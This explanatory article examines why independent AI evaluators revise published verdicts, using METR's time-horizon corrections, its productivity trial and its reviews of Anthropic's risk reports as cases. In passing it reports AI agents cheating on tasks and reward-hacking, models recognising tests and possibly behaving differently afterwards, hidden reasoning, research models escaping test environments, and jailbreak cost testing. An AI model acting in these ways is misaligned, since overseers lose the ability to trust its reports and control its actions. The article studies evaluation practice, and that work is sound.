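# How independent AI evaluators can revise their verdicts and keep public trust

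## What an AI evaluator's verdict is and why it changes

An AI evaluator is an organisation that tests or reviews AI systems it did not build and publishes what it finds. Its verdict is the conclusion it publishes about a system or company, given as a score, grade, risk level or recommendation. Evaluators exist because developers would otherwise assess their own systems. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury of the testing group Humane Intelligence objected that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Outside checking is still limited, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the founding framework of the audit institute AVERI, rates it as less rigorous than the third-party scrutiny of consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

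Verdicts also change after publication, and a developer who dislikes the change may call it a sign of bias. Whether the accusation is fair depends mostly on why the verdict changed, and readers often cannot see the reason.

### Who evaluates, and what they publish

In July 2026, the nonprofit tester FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models, meaning to make them reliably break their safety rules and help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. The verdict, published in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is a ranking of the models from least to most secure.

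Governments have their own institutes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members, including the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The American member is part of NIST, the US standards agency, and was called CAISI when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with freely downloadable weights, in April 2026. Its verdict, given in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, was that the model was about eight months behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day.

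Benchmark keepers maintain a set of tests and use them to test each new model when it comes out. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the company Gray Swan, held 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports in early December 2026. One benchmark measures how often an AI agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

Some groups grade companies instead of models. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed safety framework, but finds that developers' frameworks generally have "weak teeth". Verdicts like these rely more on documents and judgement than on experiments, so they are easier to dispute.

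Even a percentage score has to be interpreted before it is useful. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, Manheim asks whether 90% on a test is excellent or merely good, and answers that it depends. So an evaluator can revise the measurement itself or only its interpretation of it.

### Four causes of revision

A revision is any change to a published verdict. It is a *correction* if the evaluator made a mistake, and an *evidence update* if the original verdict was sound given what was known at the time but new facts have since emerged. It is a *method change* if the evaluator changed the test or the scoring rule, and a *product change* if someone, usually the developer, changed what was tested.

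Take an invented model and an invented test. In March an evaluator sends the model 200 requests for dangerous help. The model refuses 140 of them, and the evaluator publishes a safeguard score of 70. In June the evaluator replaces the 70 with a 55, which is 110 refusals. Any of these histories would produce exactly that change:

| Cause | What happened | Was 70 right in March? | Did the model change? |
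|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | A dropped connection had left 30 replies blank, and the scoring program counted the blanks as refusals. On a second try the model answered all 30. | No | No |
| Evidence update | The developer released the model's reasoning logs. In 30 of the refusals the model had recognised the test and refused for that reason, so they are no guide to what it does with real users. | Too high, but sound on the evidence then available | No |
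| Method change | The evaluator stopped counting a reply as a refusal if the model declined and then gave part of the answer anyway. That covered 30 replies. | Yes, under the old rule | No |
| Product change | The developer loosened a filter that had been blocking harmless questions, and 30 of the dangerous requests now get through as well. | Yes | Yes |

These causes call for different reactions. If the cause was a correction, anyone who chose the model in March because of its 70 relied on a wrong score, and the scores of all other models that went through the same scoring program are now in doubt. After a method change, the model is exactly as safe as it was, but its 55 can't be compared with other models' old scores until the evaluator rescores those too. If they all lose fifteen points, the ranking won't change. After a product change, any complaint should go to the developer. An evidence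 update is more awkward, because the model was never as safe as the 70 suggested, yet the evaluator did nothing wrong with the evidence it had.

The two numbers are the same in every row. To find the cause, a reader needs something besides the score.

An AI evaluator's verdict can change because the product has changed. SecureBio, which tests how models handle biology questions, reruns the same prompts on models after their release. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 engaged with 37.3% of a set of benign and borderline questions on October 29 and 56.7% on November 5, although neither the model's name nor the questions had changed. SecureBio could call this a product change because it had also recorded how the refusals came about, and the filtering system around the model was producing fewer blocks. Anthropic wrote in documentation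 published days later that it had been reducing false alarms in its safety filters.

A verdict can also change for several reasons at once. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that prompt formats and settings are part of what a test measures, so an evaluator who adjusts a setting has changed the method even if every question stays the same. The paper adds that an apparent failure by the model may come from an ambiguous task or a broken harness (the software that runs the test). If an evaluator repairs its harness and tightens its scoring rule in the same week, the new score reflects both changes. The evaluator can separate their effects only by applying one change at a time and publishing the score at each step.

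### Noise, error and bias

Some movement has no cause worth the name. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that the same input can give different outputs depending on the model version, its settings or plain chance. The part due to chance is noise, and its likely size is easy to estimate. Suppose the 200 requests are a random sample of the dangerous requests that users might send. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values that the data leave plausible, is then roughly

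0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) = 0.70 ± 0.064,

or 64 to 76. A score of 55 is well outside it. Had the evaluator used only 20 requests, the same formula would give about 50 to 90, and a drop from 14 refusals to 11 could easily be luck. An evaluator that reruns a small test and publishes the pooled result has made an evidence update: it has more data, and made no mistake the first time.

An error is a mistake that makes a verdict wrong, like the blank replies in the table. It can make a developer look better or worse than it should. Bias is a lean toward or against one party, whether or not anyone intends it.

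A single revision is very weak evidence of bias. If honest mistakes are as likely to help a given developer as to hurt it, one mistake will hurt it half the time. Ten independent mistakes would all hurt it only about once in 1,024 times, so a run like that would be stronger evidence. A critic who alleges bias therefore needs a record of many verdicts.

The choice of what to recheck can introduce bias. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, says that assessors who replicate tests seldom rerun everything. They concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold. This is a sensible use of limited time, but an evaluator that is surprised only when a particular company does well will look for mistakes only in those results. Its published corrections will then all count against that company,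 and the pattern will be biased even though each correction is valid.

An evaluator's credibility, meaning how much readers rely on its verdicts, can also differ from its accuracy, meaning how close those verdicts are to the truth. Before June, the evaluator with the faulty scoring program had more credibility than it deserved. When it publishes the correction, its accuracy rises, but its credibility may well fall. A rival with the same fault that never rechecked its results would leave its wrong number in place and have no correction on its record. Public standing is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's work. Ideally, readers would rely on an evaluator about as much as its accuracy warrants.

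### What evaluators depend on

Evaluators need developers' cooperation for much of this work, starting with access to the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, observe that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their tests less rigorous. Developers largely set these terms. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment goes.

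The model an evaluator tests before release may also differ from the one the public gets, so the verdict may already be out of date when it is published. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK's AI Security Institute had been unable to verify how well the final configuration worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

Shallow access also hides facts that would later force an evidence update. Apollo Research (2026), a testing organisation, warns of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A deceptive model with that ability could behave well in the test and differently afterwards. Apollo recommends deeper access, including to the model's internal workings. Developers have offered some. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme of November 2026 looked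 much more restrictive, and many safety researchers told NPR that it fell short (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Evaluators depend almost entirely on developers for information about events inside the companies. After OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems, Holz wrote in *Who checks what AI can do?* that nobody outside those labs could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

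Developers also have a say in what evaluators publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints excerpts from its contracts with assessors, who sign non-disclosure agreements and need written approval before they publish their work. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that Anthropic's outside testers could publish after the company reviewed their work and possibly asked for text to be removed. The OpenAI excerpts don't mention corrections, but read literally, the approval rule would cover a correction like any other publication, so an evaluator that found a mistake in its work on an unreleased model would need OpenAI's approval to say so. One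 excerpt exempts results from versions that OpenAI has already released, which leaves evaluators more freedom to retest later.

Money is the other constraint. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors regardless of their results, and some decline. The usual alternative is philanthropy. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls it unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes a common fund that developers would pay into. One tester told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that checking whether a model can exploit unpublished software flaws would mean buying such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Evaluators have to fund rechecks of old verdicts from the same budget as tests of the newest models.

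Publicly funded evaluators depend on the government instead. Staff at the US centre now report to the White House, and the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It still publishes some material, as NIST released draft testing guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment later the same month.

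By September 2026 these dependencies had become a political issue. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing safety and benchmarking groups too close to the leading companies. Critics singled out people at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, for ties to the companies and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people regard advanced AI as a grave danger. As examples of company ties, they noted that a lead outside investigator of an incident involving OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee had left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended.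 The first complaint suggests a bias toward the developers and the second a bias against them, so critics could attribute a change in a METR verdict to bias whichever way it moved.

Curi also reported scientific doubts from Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, who said that many evaluations leave out critical components, such as how much a model's responses vary. That criticism is more useful because anyone can check it against a published test. A commenter on the forum post *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* argues similarly that expertise is rare, that people will move between companies and evaluators, and that critics should challenge specific decisions instead of associations. The commenter does take one structural worry seriously, that evaluators may fear losing access to models if they speak out.

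These verdicts will soon matter more. From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). California and dozens of countries also want mandatory audits, and CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

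An evaluator that discovers its score of 70 should have been 55 has two bad options. If it leaves the 70 in place, buyers and regulators will keep relying on a false verdict, and whoever eventually finds the error can also accuse the evaluator of concealing it. If it publishes the 55, it admits the error on the record, and critics can cite that as evidence of incompetence or bias, sometimes correctly.

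## METR's corrected time-horizon figures and outdated productivity result

Critics have accused METR's staff of ties to AI companies and to effective altruism. METR has revised its best-known measurement, the *time horizon*, several times and left a fairly full record of its reasons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. A second METR result, from an experiment on programmers' productivity, needed no correction but was out of date within a year.

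### How METR computes a time horizon

METR starts with about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, because one very slow attempt distorts it less than it would an ordinary average. For tasks with no usable human time, METR uses an estimate. These tasks make up 29% of the total, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

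Each model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. The number of attempts is six according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the results appear, and typically eight according to a note that METR wrote in March 2026. METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

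- p is the predicted chance that the model passes a task.
- t is the time the task takes a human.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon.
- β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. METR's software finds the h and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks.

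Take an invented model with h = 120 minutes and β = 0.6. On a 30-minute task, β(log h − log t) is 0.6 × log 4, or about 0.83 (the logarithms are natural ones), so the predicted success rate is 70%. On an eight-hour task the same sum gives −0.83, and the rate is 30%. To find the 80% horizon, note that σ(x) is 0.8 when x is log 4. Solving for t gives

80% horizon = h(1/4)^(1/β) = 120 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) ≈ 12 minutes.

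So a model with a two-hour horizon may be dependable, in this fairly weak sense, only on tasks of 12 minutes or less. A steeper slope of β = 1 would raise the 80% horizon to 30 minutes and leave the 50% horizon at two hours. The slope matters here because that is where METR made its mistake.

The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5, from OpenAI, had a horizon of a little over two hours in the first version of the measurement. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that it always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The figure also applies only to the kind of work tested. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter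 on computer tasks that require looking at a screen.

METR calculates its confidence intervals by randomly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts thousands of times, refitting the curve each time and reporting the range that covers 95% of the results. These intervals are wide. METR's first estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR, admitted having "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

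### Version 1.1, January 2026

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less and that models were increasingly able to complete them. In January 2026 METR therefore released version 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Of the 53 changed tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human completion time and 13 got both.

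This was mainly a method change, but it had corrections inside it. METR says that the tasks it removed or modified were generally confusing, had errors in their scoring or were easy to "reward-hack", meaning that a model could get the points without doing the work. The models themselves had not changed, and yet some of their figures moved a long way:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
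|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

METR's revised time-horizon estimates were lower for old models and higher for new ones, so the trend got steeper. For models released since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as progress being 20% more rapid, which slightly understates the change, because a doubling time a fifth shorter means growth about a quarter faster. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, since METR reused its old figures for the earliest models instead of retesting them.

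A critic who thinks METR wants to alarm people could cite that table. METR answers that most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, and that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, "a natural consequence" of adding tasks without rigid selection criteria. The slope of the famous chart therefore depends partly on which tasks METR has ready. That isn't evidence of bias, but critics would have much less reason to suspect bias if METR had fixed a selection rule in advance.

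METR did separate two of the causes. When it changed the tasks, it also moved from Vivaria, its own software for running tests, to Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute built. It therefore also ran five models on the old tasks with the new software. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 289 minutes on the old tasks in Vivaria, 270 on the old tasks in Inspect and 320 on the new tasks in Inspect. Its score fell 19 minutes with the change of software and rose 50 with the change of tasks, although some of each difference is luck, because every step involved fresh attempts. OpenAI's o3 went from 94 to 78 to 121 minutes over the same steps.

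### The penalty term, March 2026

On February 20, 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its time-horizon results. The site Aigazine reported the model's time horizon as about 14.5 hours, with a confidence interval from six hours to nearly 98, and called it the highest METR had published. Eleven days later, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave the new interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

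The mistake was an extra term. METR's software was supposed to maximise the likelihood of the observed results. It was actually maximising

10 × (log-likelihood) − β²,

so it paid a price for every steep slope and settled on a β that was too small. Statisticians call this regularisation and often do it on purpose, to stop a model from chasing noise. Here METR concedes that pulling the slopes toward zero "was not well motivated".

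A curve that is too shallow overstates the strongest models' time horizons. Suppose a model passes 80% of two-hour tasks and, for simplicity, that the curve has to go through that point. With β = 1, the formula puts the model's 50% horizon at eight hours. With β = 0.8, the curve falls more slowly and doesn't reach 50% until about 11.3 hours, even though the model's performance is the same. The effect is reversed for a weak model, since most of the tasks lie beyond its horizon. If it passes 20% of two-hour tasks, the same flattening lowers its horizon from 30 minutes to 21.

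In METR's data, the fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' less. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by about 17%, equivalent to about five weeks of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. The error was largest for the model that people were talking about, but it made very little difference to anyone's view of how fast AI is improving.

This revision only corrected an error. The tasks, attempts and model stayed the same, and the old figure was already wrong when METR published it. The error exaggerated the abilities of the newest systems, which would suit both an evaluator that wanted to raise the alarm and a developer with a product to sell. METR corrected it even though doing so lowered its own record-breaking figure.

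### What METR published with the fix

METR keeps a dated log of updates on its results page, next to links to its code and raw data, and readers can still see the version 1.0 figures alongside version 1.1. The March 3 entry calls the problem a "mistake", a plainer word than most organisations use. But the entry is only one sentence long and doesn't include how much any figure changed. A reader who had quoted the 14.5-hour figure could learn from the log that METR had corrected something, but not that this figure had dropped by a sixth.

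The March note gives the sizes of the changes by comparing METR's old and new fits for every model. It also tests other choices that METR could reasonably have made, which the correction did not require, because its author reasons that one clear mistake "naturally raises concerns that there might be others". Most of the discussion concerns Opus 4.6, which was closest to the limit of what the tasks could measure and therefore most sensitive to assumptions.

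| Choice | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| With the penalty mistake | about 14.5 hours |
| As corrected | 11 h 59 min |
| Pretending it passed every task under 15 minutes | about 9 hours |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Leaving out public tasks and adjusting for errors | 5 h 20 min |

In the third row, giving the model better results lowers its 50% horizon and nearly doubles its 80% horizon, to over two hours. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so an occasional failure on one flattens the whole curve, and the flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper again. The same mechanism was behind the penalty mistake, but here it comes from the shape of the curve METR chose, and METR hasn't changed it because there is no single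 correct alternative. The author tried about a dozen other curves and got 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of around 1.5.

Another worry is that a developer might have trained its model on the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite. Leaving those tasks out changes the 50% horizon by 5 to 10% for most models, but cuts it by 40% for Opus 4.6. Nearly all of that cut comes from a handful of machine-learning research problems, on which Opus 4.5 scored between 0% and 50% and Opus 4.6 scored between 86% and 100%. METR asked Anthropic, which said it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks. METR also ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR guesses that Opus 4.6 is just good at this type of problem. If so, the 12-hour figure is legitimate, but it is still uncomfortable that so few tasks can add nearly five hours.

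The human completion times are also uncertain. METR calculates that four in five of its estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the truth. Many of the tasks that appear longest probably do so because somebody overestimated them, which inflates the horizons of the models that pass them. To gauge the size of this effect, the author added still more noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero noise, which gave the figure of 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is rough. In some simulations the extra noise made no difference, and in others it more than doubled the horizon.

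METR concludes that reasonable choices generally keep the estimate within the published confidence interval, which is fair when each choice is taken alone. But combining the last two adjustments gives between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, depending on the curve, and a couple of these results fall just under the interval's lower limit of 5.3 hours. Nearly all the alternatives lower the estimate for Opus 4.6, so 12 hours is probably a high estimate, though METR continued to show it.

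### Running out of hard tasks

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon figures, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The notice changed no figures, but it limited what readers could conclude from them, because the upper half of several intervals was now in the range METR considered unreliable.

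The reason is a shortage of long tasks. None takes longer than 30 hours, and of the 31 that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time. If a model passes nearly every task, there are almost no failures to fit the curve to, so METR can tell that the model's horizon is long but not how long. Cotra expected that METR might struggle to build hard enough tasks for the rest of the year. She also doubted that the time-horizon concept would last much longer, because a month of human work usually splits into shorter pieces that several people or AI agents could do in parallel.

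METR's next attempt came on November 20, 2026, with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR introduced much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, where success is a matter of judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Progress was still exponential on tasks that a program can check.

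These details come from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The summary is also a small example of how a revised number can be mistaken for the original. According to the summary, METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months, but the original figure was about seven months. METR later found a doubling time of roughly four months for more recent models.

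### What outside reanalyses left standing

Because the data are public, people outside METR have redone the analysis. Some of them think METR got parts of it wrong, mostly individual horizons, but their estimates of the doubling time are close to METR's.

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. In their fit, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. If they are right, going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart. Their curves predict held-out results better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures they used, and their horizons for some older models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Nguyen and Fithian nevertheless write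 that they "do not challenge" the exponential growth. Oddly, when they estimated each model's general ability directly, without converting it into human time, the results lined up almost perfectly with METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore measure ability well, but in slightly wrong units.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis from earlier in 2026, estimated a doubling time of about 4.3 months, again close to METR's. But it objected that the data fit steady exponential growth and accelerating growth equally well. Models would reach a horizon of 125 years between 2031 and 2033 if growth is steady, and between 2028 and 2032 if it accelerates. The paper also argued that METR's *80%* horizons were about ten times too long, because METR computes success on a task of typical difficulty for its length and ignores the unusually hard tasks that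 lower the average.

People who work on the measurement replied in the comments that this misdescribed METR's method. METR fits its curve to all the attempts at each length, including those on hard tasks, so the curve already accounts for the drag. The post's author accepted that the description was wrong, but not that this made METR's figure right. Meanwhile, a statistician working with METR had built a similar model whose 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's. Two competent attempts at the same correction had therefore moved the number in opposite directions. The likeliest explanation offered was that they differed in how they treated tasks whose human times were only estimated. I don't think anyone should put much weight on an 80% horizon until that is settled.

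*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the human completion times behind the horizons. METR excludes people who tried a task and failed because, it says, they often failed for irrelevant reasons. Counting those attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, whereas most of the adjustments in METR's own note lower them. An error in the human times as large as the ordinary spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

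The trend should be more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. Horizons have grown from a few seconds to about 12 hours, a factor of more than ten thousand, and an error that doubled every model's horizon would not change the slope. Only an error that differs between old and new models could change it. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger people working on the harder tasks, which would cause such an error, and the public data can't rule this out. METR reports a related concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the long tasks have no measured times, so a systematic error in the estimates could distort how much progress appears to have sped up in 2025.

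All three reanalyses reuse METR's tasks and recorded attempts, so they can check its calculations but not its choice of tasks. METR itself considers the tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and version 1.1 showed that a new selection could shorten the recent doubling time by a fifth, more than any of ErnestScribbler's variations did. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the results for 2025 rested on just 14 tasks whose topics were public, and that a developer could raise its score by training on cybersecurity contests. METR has pointed to similar trends on other benchmarks, but a critic replying at Transformer objects that those benchmarks also have guessed human times, unrealistic tasks and developers who train hard for them. If so, the similar trends are weaker support for METR's results, because the same faults could distort them all.

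### The productivity trial

METR's other much-quoted number comes from an experiment in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval +2% to +39%). The programmers had predicted that AI would save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had.

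The tools then improved, and METR ran the experiment again from August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In February 2026 it published estimates for the two groups:

| Trial | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

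A minus sign means the work went faster. Both new intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group. But METR's main objection to its own data was that by then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

A randomised trial of AI tools needs developers who will work with or without AI, as assigned. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who did join, between 30% and 50% told METR that they were holding back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the other six. AI saves 20% of the time overall, but if the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the result will show no saving, even if the other six are randomised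 correctly.

Task times had also become less reliable, because a developer who starts several AI agents and does something else while they run can't easily say how many hours went into any one task. METR concluded that AI probably was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much, and that it would have to redesign the experiment.

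METR never corrected the 19% figure and, by its own account, didn't need to. The figure remains the best estimate of how AI tools from early 2025 affected those 16 people's work on those projects, but it can no longer be used to describe the present. In the terms used for other verdicts, this is largely a product change, although the second measurement was too unreliable to provide a replacement.

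METR had tried to word its 2025 productivity study so that readers would not apply the result too broadly. The title, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, specifies the date of the tools and the kind of developer but not the result. That makes it a clumsy headline, but someone who finds the paper two years later can see from the title that it may be out of date. The accompanying post listed conclusions that the trial did not support, including that AI fails to speed up most software developers and that it would fail to help these same developers in the near future.

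METR's caveats were lost as its results spread. People repeated that AI makes programmers 19% slower without giving a date or mentioning that the study covered experts working on code they already knew, and they kept repeating it after the tools had changed. METR presented the follow-up even more cautiously, placing the estimates inside an announcement that it was changing the design of its experiment. Readers still picked out the −18% estimate and reported that METR now found AI made developers 18% faster. They left out the interval, the −4% estimate for the 47 new developers and METR's own judgement that the data were unreliable. Together, the two misreadings look like a complete reversal, from 19% slower to 18% faster, which METR never claimed.

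## METR's successive reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anyone can download METR's time-horizon data and redo the calculation, but outsiders can't do that with most of the evidence behind METR's reviews of Anthropic. METR has published a series of these reviews since October 2025. In nearly every one, it was judging a newer model, a different danger or a rewritten argument, so the reviews aren't clear evidence that METR has grown more worried, though they can seem to be when read in order.

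### How a review works

Anthropic writes a report arguing that some catastrophic risk from its models is low. METR reads the report, usually along with some nonpublic material, asks questions, and publishes its opinion of the argument.

In its two reviews of spring 2026, METR rated each major claim on three criteria. *Adequacy of information* is whether Anthropic explains its evidence clearly or leaves gaps that it could easily fill. *Analytical rigor* is whether the reasoning supports the claim. *Agreement* is whether METR believes the claim, based on evidence from any source. METR calls a problem "significant" if it creates real uncertainty but does not overturn the report's key conclusion, and "critical" if it is serious enough that METR rejects that conclusion. It found no critical problems in either review.

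Because agreement gets its own mark, METR can call an argument poor and still accept its conclusion. In May 2026 it did exactly that.

### Sabotage risk, October 2025 and March 2026

Anthropic's first report, a pilot, covered sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage risk is the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic put this risk at "very low but not negligible". METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), although the review's summary calls the risk just "low".

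METR and Anthropic disagreed mainly about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the claim was too vague about which tasks counted as complex, and doubted that it held for simple thoughts such as noticing a test. In theory, the model could do a good deal of "instinctual" reasoning toward goals its developers never intended, and Anthropic's tests might not reveal it. METR thought this unlikely in such a limited model, so the objection lowered its confidence only slightly.

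In March 2026 METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". METR was agreeing with the same phrase of Anthropic's in both reviews. It never argued that the risk had fallen between the models, though the change from "low" to "very low" in its summaries could suggest that. METR gave no number for either label in its summaries.

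METR rated 15 claims in the March review. It found significant problems with the reasoning behind seven of them but rejected none. It marked one "uncertain", the claim that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding bad goals from Anthropic's tests. Many of those tests used artificial scenarios, and METR expected models could recognise them as artificial. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour, such as cheating, that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself and relied mostly on a small staff survey.

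METR had therefore not changed its mind since October. It was judging a new model and a new report, and it still worried about hidden reasoning. It accepted the report's conclusion partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This evidence from outside the report is reasonable, but it came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

METR did change some of its marks during the review, because Anthropic sent it more information. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for ones that reward a model for seeking power. METR first rated Anthropic's limited explanation of the scan as a significant problem, then downgraded it to a minor one after seeing further results. METR also learned that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that Anthropic had then done a basic check of those by hand. Readers have to take METR's word for these evidence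 updates.

Anthropic also told METR that its test of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected mistakes.

### May 2026: a weak argument for a conclusion METR accepted

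METR's next review also concerned Opus 4.6 but covered a different danger, automated R&D. This is the possibility that AI could do research by itself and so speed up dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe this way was very low. METR agreed, but called the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this". It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone.

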